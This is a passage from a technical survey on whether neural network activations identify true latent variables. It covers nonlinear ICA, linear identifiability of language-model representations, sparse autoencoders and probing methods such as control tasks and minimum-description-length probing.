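Here ε is 1 minus the average correlation with the true sources, and Δ is the smallest divergence between the source distributions of any two contexts. A positive Δ is not enough for recovery. Gaussian clouds that differ only in their means have a positive Δ, but we have just seen that no amount of data identifies their sources.

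The experiments don't support the formula well either. It predicts that the error falls like N to the power −0.5, but the best of 15 training setups achieved a power of only −0.0014, so more data barely helped. Jiang recommends about 5,000 samples for ten sources to reach a correlation of 0.9 when Δ is 1, but another experiment in the same paper used exactly those numbers and reached correlations of only 0.35 to 0.47. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimization, and the error did fall with more data when training started near the true solution. Even so, the formula can't be relied on to predict how much data a featurizer needs.

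### What could serve as u for activations

For activations, a good u must vary the distributions of the network's variables in enough ways without changing f, the way the network encodes them. The variables must also be independent within each context.

The contexts also have to overlap. The proofs compare how probable the same point is in different contexts, and Yi and colleagues assume that every context gives a positive density to almost every combination of source values. If each context occupied a separate region of activation space, a flexible featurizer could use a different false solution in each region, for example one from the Darmois construction.

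For the same reason, u can't simply be a function of x. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example x1 = s1 + s2 with u = x1. Given u, s1 equals u − s2, so the sources are completely dependent. This is a serious obstacle for language models, because h often contains a lot of information about the prompt.

| Candidate for u | Is f the same in every context? | Do the contexts overlap? | Further difficulty |
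|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Uncertain, since the network may encode a variable differently in a question and in a list | Not if h reveals the wording | New wording need not change how often each value occurs |
| Task label | Uncertain, for the same reason | Not if the prompt states the task | A label that gives the answer can make the variables dependent |
| Token position | Perhaps approximately | Not if h reveals the position | Neighbouring positions may have nearly the same effect |
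| Training checkpoint | No, the weights differ | Only partly, since activations can drift | The inputs, and so the factors behind them, keep the same distribution |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes, if both prompts go through the same network | No, the partner fixes every unedited concept | Someone has to know the concept in advance |

Hierarchical equality shows how task labels can go wrong. Let u be the correct answer. When the answer is True, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" have the same truth value, so each completely determines the other, even if the two are independent overall.

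Contexts that are too easy to recognise can also make training fail in practice. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which a single observed variable could distinguish the time segments. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately without unmixing anything, and it failed to recover the sources. A prompt template that leaves an obvious trace in h could cause the same failure. Separately, results from the observed templates may not extend to new ones. Yi and colleagues prove that two models that agree on the observed contexts also agree on a new one only if the relations between their log-density ratios extend to it.

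A counterfactual pair consists of two prompts that differ in one concept. In contrastive theory, we can treat the second prompt's activations as u, as Lyu and Fu do with a second view of the same item. But their theorem assumes that every source varies randomly between the two views, and a careful edit changes only one source, so the theorem doesn't apply.

The pairs can still be informative. In the sum-and-difference example, raising s1 alone changed both false coordinates, so a single pair known to differ in one source would have shown that they were false. But edits to text rarely change only one thing. Turning "the cat sleeps" into "the cats sleep" changes the verb as well as the noun.

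A more promising option is to keep the wording fixed and vary only how often each value occurs. For an addition task, a researcher could make one set of prompts in which the first number is usually small, another in which the second number is usually small, and so on. The variable u would record which set a prompt came from. Any prompt could appear in any set, so the contexts overlap and u cannot be determined from h. The network also stays the same across sets. This solves the problems with the context, but the problems with the concepts themselves remain.

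### Dependent, discrete and numerous concepts

Some dependence between concepts is harmless because context can remove it. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) point out in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that "wings" and "feathers" are related overall but may become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. No context makes a carry digit independent of the digits being added while those digits still vary freely. A method that looks for independent sources might recover the digits, but it would have no coordinate left for the carry. The same problem arises for intermediate variables in general, because an algorithm computes them from other variables.

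Truth values and other discrete variables have no smooth density, so the derivatives in the proof don't exist. Activations raise a similar problem, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length and so finitely many activation vectors. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that their result covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations suggest that recovery may still be possible with discrete observations. Extra contexts can rule out some false discrete variables, such as the coordinate "L and R differ", which passes the independence test only in contexts where L is true half the time.

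The 2019 theorem also requires many contexts. If a layer encodes 10,000 concepts, it requires 20,001 contexts, all with sufficiently different effects. And if a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, as many researchers suspect happens in language models, f can't be both smooth and invertible when the concepts vary freely.

Zheng and colleagues use classes as the contexts, and replace the requirement for 2n + 1 of them with a condition on which classes involve which concepts. For each concept, some group of classes must include exactly one that involves it, and the others in the group must together involve all the remaining concepts. The model must also use no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does. The concepts must still be continuous and independent given the class.

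When the condition fails for some concepts, comparing two classes can still separate some concepts from others. Suppose sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". The comparison separates "shell" from everything that sharks involve, but it doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body". If all dog breeds bark and are furry, no comparison of breeds can separate those two concepts. For a large language model, such partial results are a more realistic goal than recovering every concept.

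Small violations of the assumptions may also be tolerable. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) proves approximate recovery when f nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points. This is an assumption about the encoding and does not replace a good u.

### Factors of the data and variables of the computation

Even if every assumption held, the theorems would only guarantee recovering the factors that make activations vary, which the network may not use in its computation. For example, some addition prompts end with a full stop and others don't. If h encodes this difference, the method can recover it as a source even if the later layers ignore it.

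The opposite error is more troubling. Suppose that, in hierarchical equality, an early layer only copies the four objects forward. A researcher prepares two contexts that differ only in how often the left pair matches, which is 20% of inputs in the first and 80% in the second. An activation vector h with a matching left pair is then four times as likely in the second context as in the first, and one without a match is four times as likely in the first. Nothing else about h helps to tell the contexts apart, so a contrastive classifier needs only the truth value of "the left pair matches". A flexible featurizer will compute it by comparing the two objects.

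In one sense the method has succeeded, because this truth value is a real factor of the data that the researcher varied on purpose. But the layer never computed it, and interchange interventions won't reveal this, just as they didn't when DAS trained a featurizer to compare the pair. Training the featurizer without looking at the network's outputs doesn't help either, because that guards against picking the wrong variable, and here the variable is the right one. The auxiliary variable gives no information about how much of the computation the featurizer did itself.

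## What training fixes about a language model's activations

The theorems of nonlinear ICA treat activations as data of unknown origin. A language model's activations, however, come from training on a known task, predicting the next token, and this task limits what they can look like. The limits are tightest at the last layer, where the model turns activations into probabilities with a simple formula:

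p(y|x) ∝ exp(h(x) · w(y))

x is the text so far, and h(x) is the activation vector just before the final linear layer. The model also learns an *unembedding* vector w(y) for each token y. The dot product h(x) · w(y) is the token's *logit*, its score before the model rescales the scores into probabilities.

### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose two separately trained models give every token the same probability after every text. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that the two models' last-layer activations then differ only by a linear map, as long as the unembeddings are diverse enough.

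The proof compares the probabilities of two tokens, y1 and y0. The normalizing factor cancels in their ratio, so

log p(y1|x) − log p(y0|x) = (w(y1) − w(y0)) · h(x)

The other model has its own h′ and w′ but the same probabilities, which gives

(w(y1) − w(y0)) · h(x) = (w′(y1) − w′(y0)) · h′(x)

If the activation vectors have d coordinates, we can write this equation for d different tokens, each compared with y0, and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices W and W′. Then W h(x) = W′ h′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

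h(x) = W⁻¹W′ h′(x)

and the matrix W⁻¹W′ is the same for every text.

For example, let d = 2 and compare "cat" and "dog" with "the". Say the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. If the log-ratios after a text are 2 and 1, the first model's activation h must be (2, 1) and the second model's activation h′ must be (1, 0). If the log-ratios are 4 and 3, h must be (4, 3) and h′ must be (2, 1). For every text, h′ = (h1/2, h2 − h1/2).

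The requirement that W and W′ be invertible is the *diversity condition*. Meeting it takes at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and its vocabulary has about 50,000. Roeder and colleagues point out that randomly initialized unembeddings almost never fail the condition.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a version that doesn't need the condition and also covers models of different widths. If the unembedding differences span only part of the space, only the component of h(x) in that part affects the predictions. Matching predictions fix that component up to a linear map and leave the rest of h(x) unconstrained. A probe might therefore read a property from the unconstrained part, which has no influence on the output.

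### What matching predictions leave open

Roeder's theorem relates one model to another, not to the true variables. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if retraining gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if it matches hidden factors that generated the data.

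The theorem doesn't imply that models encode variables linearly, either. If one model places true and false statements on two concentric circles, an equivalent model may place them on two concentric ellipses, and no line separates them in either model. Marconato and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, a linear probe on a text's activations might predict how the model would answer if "Is the text written in English?" came next. If this works in one model, it works in every equivalent one, provided the property depends only on the part of the activations that affects predictions. This explains why models would share linear properties, but not why they have them.

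Real models also never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions may not guarantee linearly related activations. Training lowers the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose divergence from each other approaches zero while their activations remain nonlinearly related. The construction makes the unembeddings very long, so both models become almost certain of the same token and their probabilities nearly agree, however different their activations are. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead uses a distance between the models' logits, which does limit how much their last-layer representations can differ.

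Roeder and colleagues tested how well the result holds for real models. They ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and found the linear maps that made the activations of each pair of models as correlated as possible. The last layers matched much better than the three earlier layers they tried. In an experiment on images, the match improved with more data and with larger networks.

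### Earlier layers

It makes sense that the earlier layers matched less well, because a flexible enough network could distort its activations at one layer and undo the distortion at the next without changing any prediction. Yet researchers most want to examine the middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

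Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extend the theory to such layers by assuming that the rest of the network roughly preserves distances. Suppose the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If training fixes the network's outputs, then the activations of two trained models agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the network. The square root makes this bound grow quickly. Distorting distances by 1% (L = 0.01) already allows an error of 0.14 × cΔ, and distorting them by 10% allows 0.46 × cΔ.

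The assumption is also hard to reconcile with a network that computes something. In hierarchical equality, the later layers map many different sets of four objects to the same answer, so they have to bring together activations that started far apart. This makes L large, so the bound is weak for the layers before the comparisons.

### When the activations match the factors behind the data

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, make a stronger claim. They argue that ordinary training for classification can recover the true hidden factors up to a linear map. (*Cross-entropy* is the usual training loss, the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.)

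Their theorem assumes that each item has a hidden vector s on a sphere of radius 1, and that some one-to-one function turns s into the input x. Each class c has a centre vc on the same sphere, and the items of the class scatter evenly around it:

p(s|c) ∝ exp(κ vc · s)

The number κ determines how tightly each class clusters around its centre, and it is the same for every class. There must also be enough classes, with centres that are well spread out.

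If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a class for a given item:

p(c|s) ∝ exp(κ vc · s)

This formula has the same form as the network's own, with κs in place of h(x) and vc in place of the unembedding. We can therefore use the true factors as the second model in Roeder's proof. If a network predicts the true class probabilities, its activations must be a linear function of s.

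The labels don't need to be meaningful. The theorem holds even when every training item is its own class, as long as its geometric assumptions are met. But it can't identify the individual factors, and the same limit applies to Gaussian clusters that differ only in their means.

Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 100 classes. With five hidden factors, a linear map from the learned activations explained 99.8% of the factors' variance. This fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. With five factors and very tight clusters (κ = 50), it was only 65.5%. All of these data sets met the theorem's assumptions, so meeting them doesn't guarantee good recovery in practice.

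They also tested two standard image classifiers on properties that people had annotated, such as texture and shape. Linear probes predicted most of the properties better than chance. But probes could also predict some of them, such as brightness, from an untrained network or from the raw pixels, so those successes are weak evidence for the theorem. In their experiments on artificial images, they left out periodic factors such as orientation because a network may map these onto a curve. A nonlinear featurizer might be useful for exactly these factors.

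None of the tests used a language model, and text probably doesn't satisfy the assumptions. In next-token prediction each token is a class, so the assumptions would require all the texts that can precede "the" to form one round cluster, as tight as the cluster for "Paris".

### Concepts as log-probabilities

A theorem in Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Concept Component Analysis*, is designed for text. It treats concepts such as tense or topic as discrete hidden variables c1, c2 and so on, which may depend on one another in any way. Under three conditions, the last-layer activations are approximately

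h(x) ≈ A × [log p(c1|x), log p(c2|x), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix, b is a fixed vector, and each concept contributes one log-probability for each of its possible values. For example, if a text is 99% likely to be in the past tense, the two entries for "past" and "not past" are −0.01 and −4.6. The activations thus encode how strongly the text supports each value.

The first condition is diversity, as in Roeder's theorem. The second is that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts. The third is that the distribution of concepts hardly changes from one next token to another. Liu and colleagues defend this third condition by arguing that a token usually involves only a few concepts and that many tokens share each concept.

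This last condition seems too strong. The change is measured by *total variation distance*, which is at least as large as the change in the probability of any single concept. If the next token is "cats" rather than "cat", the probability that the noun is plural goes from almost 0 to almost 1, so the distance is almost 1, but the theorem needs it to approach 0.

Liu and colleagues train an autoencoder to undo the matrix A and recover the concepts. Its decoder is linear, and so is its encoder apart from a step to limit overfitting. They also assume that only a few concept values are likely in any given text, so they add a sparsity penalty. Because a concept that is certain has log-probability 0, they apply the penalty to the exponentials of the features instead of the features. They trained 12 variants on models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and report advantages over sparse autoencoders,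 including on 113 data sets. These comparisons check whether the features match human labels but don't test whether the model uses those features.

### What is left for a nonlinear featurizer

If a layer encodes its variables linearly and has enough dimensions for them, a linear map can separate them. A nonlinear featurizer then has no nonlinear encoding to undo, and any gain in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over the best linear map may come from the featurizer's own computation.

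The last layer is a clear case even without assumptions about the data. In hierarchical equality, the log-ratio of the probabilities of "True" and "False" is the dot product of h(x) with a single direction. Suppose a flexible featurizer finds "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" at this layer with perfect IIA. When someone changes the left value, the correct new answer depends on the right value. The network has only a dot product left to compute, so the featurizer's inverse must compute the new answer and write it into the activations.

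The argument is weaker in the middle layers because the network still applies nonlinear steps after them. It can also fail at the last layer if that layer is too narrow. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that the true logits are linear in the hidden factors and vary along n′ independent directions. If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, the part of the best encoding that affects predictions is linear in the factors, but with fewer dimensions the best encoding is generically nonlinear.

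One test of this used n′ = 8 and layers of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one for all three distributions of factors tested. With 8 or more dimensions, both encoders predicted the labels almost perfectly. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its layers may well be too narrow in this sense. If so, the best solution the model can reach could include a curved code.

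### Sparsity as the extra constraint

A linear guarantee still leaves the mixing matrix unknown, and there may be more factors than dimensions. The most common way to narrow down the possibilities is to assume that only a few factors are active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for a large dictionary of directions D and a short list of active features z for each input, such that

h ≈ Dz + b

Sparsity can determine z even when D has more columns than h has coordinates. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and h = (2, 2). If at most one feature can be active, it must be the third, with value 2. If two can be active, the first and second together, both with value 2, fit h just as well.

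Suppose a matrix D maps codes to activations, and each code has at most k active features. If two different codes give the same activations, their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries and D maps it to zero. The activations therefore determine the code if D maps no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero. Zhou and Klindt prove that a trained classifier inherits this property if the true labels depend on sparse factors through a matrix that has it. The layer must be wide enough for the logits, but the number of factors can exceed its width.

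Recovering the features is nonlinear because it requires determining which ones are active. But a featurizer that does this has much less freedom than an arbitrary invertible network, because each feature must contribute along one fixed direction.

Zhou and Klindt also prove that each neuron can represent exactly one factor if there are as many neurons as factors. The result requires non-negative, exponentially distributed factors, non-negative activations and a preference for small activations. In their simulations, neurons aligned with single factors only when both the factors and the network's outputs were non-negative.

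In practice, sparse autoencoders often don't learn a unique set of features. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) emphasize in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same autoencoder trained on the same data can learn very different features when only the random seed changes. Editing the same concept then has different effects on the activations. In the example above, switching off the third feature turns (2, 2) into (0, 0) if the code uses that feature, but does nothing if the code uses the other two.

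Squires and Ravikumar reduce the question of uniqueness to finding the changes that the assumptions about the concepts and the assumptions about the mixing both allow. In linear ICA, for instance, the sources must be independent and the mixing must be linear. Each assumption alone allows many changes, but for non-Gaussian sources, only reordering and rescaling satisfy both.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well with the same dictionary but activates different features on some inputs. Comparing only the dictionaries of two training runs can therefore make the runs look more consistent than they are.

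One remedy is to require that the reconstruction Dz always has nearly the same length as the code z. Two different codes then can't have the same reconstruction, because their difference would be a nonzero code whose reconstruction has length zero. Checking every possible combination of features would take far too long, so the method checks only the combinations that arise from pairs of codes seen in the data. If the reconstruction is good enough and the codes are varied enough, the dictionary and codes are nearly unique, up to order and sign. This requires that no two features always occur together, as barking and being furry would if every dog breed had both.

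The *identifiable sparse autoencoder* also allows negative feature values, so a single direction can replace a pair of opposite ones. It was more stable than a standard sparse autoencoder and reconstructed the activations more accurately. This kind of stability is only statistical, but it is a minimum requirement, because if two runs disagree by more than a harmless change, at most one can have found the true features.

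### Changes within and between blocks

Sparse autoencoders sometimes split a concept across several features, so the right unit may be a block of coordinates. Some methods can recover each block but not the coordinates inside it, a guarantee called *block identifiability*. That is enough for causal abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues proved that an invertible change of coordinates can break an abstraction only if it mixes blocks.

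Their example of a harmful change is the one behind the coordinate "L and R differ" in hierarchical equality. It uses exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Let x1 and x2 be binary variables in separate blocks, and define new coordinates

y1 = x1 ⊕ x2

y2 = x2

No information is lost, since x1 = y1 ⊕ y2. But consider what happens in the new coordinates when we set x1 to 0:

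| (x1, x2) | (y1, y2) | (y1, y2) after setting x1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

y1 ends up equal to y2 in every row, so the intervention copies a value instead of setting a constant. An interchange intervention can expose the problem, because swapping in the source's y1 gives x1 its correct value only if the base and source have the same x2.

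The general proof uses the abstraction that keeps the complete value of every block as a concept. A change of coordinates preserves this abstraction only if each old block is a function of just one new block. Because the whole change is invertible, it must then consist of separate invertible changes within blocks, apart from rearranging coordinates.

An abstraction that keeps less information can still hold after some mixing. In hierarchical equality with objects that are either 0 or 1, suppose one block contains the left pair (x1, x2) and the other contains the right pair (x3, x4). Replacing x1 with x1 ⊕ x3 and x2 with x2 ⊕ x3 flips both left objects if x3 is 1 and changes neither if x3 is 0. This doesn't affect whether the left pair matches, so an abstraction that keeps only whether each pair matches still holds. An abstraction that uses x1 itself as a concept fails, because recovering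 x1 now requires both blocks. Passing a test for one algorithm is therefore not evidence that a featurizer has kept the blocks separate.

Zaghw and colleagues also ran a small test on artificial data with four independent factors, s1, u1, s2 and u2. A nonlinear function of s1 and u1 and another of s2 and u2 together produced ten observed numbers. They trained autoencoders with two blocks of two coordinates each, which decode each block separately and add the results. Of one reference model and ten others, they kept the reference and the four others that reconstructed the data with an error of at most 1% of its variance.

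They then used labelled examples to find which block of the reference model held s1 and which held s2. To set s1 to a new value, they moved its block to the nearest point with that value. They transferred the edited block to the other four models with a linear map plus a shift, fitted on unlabelled data. Across 5,000 edits for each concept, the outputs differed from the exact answer by at most 1.2% of the variance. In the reference model the error was about 0.7%, almost the same as its reconstruction error without any edit.

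The edits transferred well, but the setting was favourable because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data and there was no network computation to explain. The labels supplied the map from each block to its concept. In the theorem, this map can be any function that reaches all of the concept's values. So if a block stores the two left objects, "the left pair matches" is a valid concept for it. Replacing the whole block with one that stores two matching objects has the predicted effect on the output, whether or not the layer has compared the objects.

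## Part-of-speech probes and the random-label control

Like a flexible featurizer, a probe can compute a property that the layer itself never computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a long list of properties that activations contain. It was often unclear how much of the computation the probes had done themselves.

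In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by giving each probe a second task whose answers the network could not have learned, and checking how well the probe did on it.

### A random label for every word

The main task was part-of-speech tagging. The probe takes one word's activation vector and predicts which of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, the word has in its sentence. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that processes sentences in both directions. The tags came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English sentences.

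The *control task* uses the same sentences and vectors but different labels. Hewitt and Liang gave each *word type* (distinct word in the vocabulary) one random tag, with common tags more likely, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If the tag for "cat" is "past-tense verb", "cat" has that label in every sentence. "Cats" is a different word type, so its tag is drawn separately and may be "preposition".

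Nothing about a word predicts its random label, so the probe has to memorize each word's label in training and identify the word from its vector. It does no better than chance on words that were not in the training data.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The second task was predicting *dependency edges*, the links from each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "the black cat slept", "black" links to "cat". The probe receives one word's vector and the vectors of the whole sentence, and picks the word that the given word links to. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules: always link to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

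### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

For tagging, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with probes that have one or two hidden layers. The first two are

linear: softmax(Ah + b)

one hidden layer: softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and g replaces negative numbers with zero. For edges, the simplest probe is *bilinear*: it scores a possible link from word i to word j with the product hjᵀAhi. The default hidden layers had 1,000 units. The tuned versions are those that Hewitt and Liang chose for high selectivity at little cost in accuracy.

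| Probe | Tagging accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Edge accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
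| One hidden layer, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by more than 20 points on the random labels. Even the linear probe recalls the random label 71% of the time. Choosing a probe is harder for edge prediction, because the multilayer probes are clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo holds some syntactic information that a bilinear function can't extract. That may be right, but the multilayer probes' selectivity is so close to zero that the extra accuracy could also come from the probes themselves.

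Shrinking the hidden layer was the most effective way to constrain the tagging probes. Going from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the one-layer probe's accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked well for predicting edges. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging but greatly reduced accuracy on edges. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did little for multilayer probes. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the two-layer tagging probe's selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

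The probes also made different mistakes. The one-layer probe often tagged a singular name ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name, while the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more flexible probe detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines them. If so, the probe builds the combined category itself, much as a flexible featurizer can build its own variables.

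### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes a probe to reach its accuracy. Imagine that two people have the same activation vectors, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If both already have a trained probe p, the message length is

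L = −Σ log₂ p(yi|hi)

Encoding a tag takes 1 bit if the probe gives it probability 0.5, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gives it probability 0.99. Without a probe, encoding one of 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits.

The receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, however, so the message also has to pay for it. The *variational code* charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average over θ from β of Σ log₂ pθ(yi|hi)

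Here α is a distribution over probe weights that both people agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is small if the probe works without precisely set weights.

The *online code* never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, both people train the same probe on them, and that probe shortens the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

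L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pθi(labels in block i+1 | their vectors)

K is the number of possible labels, and θi are the weights after training on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with the two-layer probe. The code lengths below are for the online code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code, real tags | Code, control |
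|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 each word has a single vector that ignores the sentence around it. A random label depends only on the word, while a real tag also depends on the sentence, so probe accuracy was higher on random labels in eight of the ten configurations that Voita and Titov tried on this layer. Code length was still shorter for the real tags in all ten.

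The variational code also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. The probe on layer 1 started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and kept 55 and 35 for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random labels.

The two measures rank layers 1 and 2 differently on how well they represent parts of speech. The code is shorter for layer 1, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. A short code means that tags are easy to extract by any route, including recognising the word. Selectivity is meant to discount that route, and words are easier to recognise from layer 1.

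Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the embeddings. Across seven linguistic tasks, the online code was always shorter for the trained model. The variational code was also shorter for the trained model, except at layer 2 on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the random copy had the shorter code (54.3 kilobits against 56.8).

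### Accuracy against complexity

A code length still combines fit and complexity into one number, and the result depends on the distribution α that someone has to choose. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, keep the two apart. They train many probes on the same vectors and plot accuracy against complexity. For linear probes they minimise

−Σ log p(yi|hi) + λ‖W‖*

where ‖W‖* is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of the probe's weight matrix. It grows with the number of directions the probe reads and the weight it gives them. Varying λ traces out a curve. For multilayer probes, they measure complexity by shuffling the labels of individual words in the training data and checking how many the probe can memorize.

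A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The overall score for each set of vectors is the *Pareto hypervolume*, the area under the curve of its optimal probes.

Their results show why simplicity alone is a bad guide. They compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on context, with vectors that only identify the word. The simplest probes did best on the word-identity vectors. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both the word-identity vectors and fastText's fixed word vectors beat BERT on tagging at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. The researchers attribute this to the task, since looking words up in the training data gives 86% accuracy on English tags.

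Full dependency parsing, in which the probe recovers the whole tree, ranked the representations in a more sensible order. In English the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for vectors that only identify the word. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

### The case for the strongest probe

Earlier that year, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had argued against restraining probes at all. Let T be a word's tag and R its activation vector. The information that R carries about T is

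I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty left once the vector is known. We can't compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's expected loss is never below it. So

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's expected loss)

The gap between the two sides is the probe's error, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and a weak probe underestimates the information.

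A network computes the vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the vectors encoding the answer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also criticise the control task itself. They see no reason to penalise memorising words, since it is part of knowing a language. They also object that the control task gives every word one fixed label, whereas real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb).

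The information-theoretic argument is sound, but it means that mutual information can't show what a network has computed. In hierarchical equality, the four input objects already determine whether the left pair matches, so a layer that has done the comparison carries no more information about the match than the input does. However, layers can differ in *ease of extraction*, meaning how simple a function, or how little data, is enough to recover the answer.

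Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this reading, and their experiments support it. Their multilayer probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about Turkish tags with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. BERT's vectors identify the word, so perfect probes would never leave more uncertainty with BERT than with fastText. The probes were trained on about 38,000 words, evidently too few to extract all the information about the tags.

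How easily a variable can be extracted also affects whether the network can use it, because later layers have to read it with a limited number of operations. Those layers include nonlinear steps, so a probe about as powerful as the part of the network that reads the variable would be a better standard than a linear probe. Neither selectivity nor code length is calibrated to that level of power.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation

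Control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because the probe has to recognise the word before it can recall the label, and the vectors determine how easy that is. Hewitt and Liang treat control accuracy as a measure of the probe alone because they assume that only the probe can solve the control task.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested the assumption on the smallest GPT-2 model. Besides ordinary probes, it used a method without a separate classifier. This method keeps the model's weights fixed, learns a series of vectors to place before the sentence, and reads the tag from the model's next-token prediction. Every method was run on both the trained model and a copy with random weights.

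| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. It was lower on the random model than on the trained model for every method, and for prompting it fell from 74% to 8%. The control task and the random model also lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model (19.8 points), which suggests that it learns more of the task itself than the other methods do, but it learns almost nothing from the random model, which suggests the opposite.

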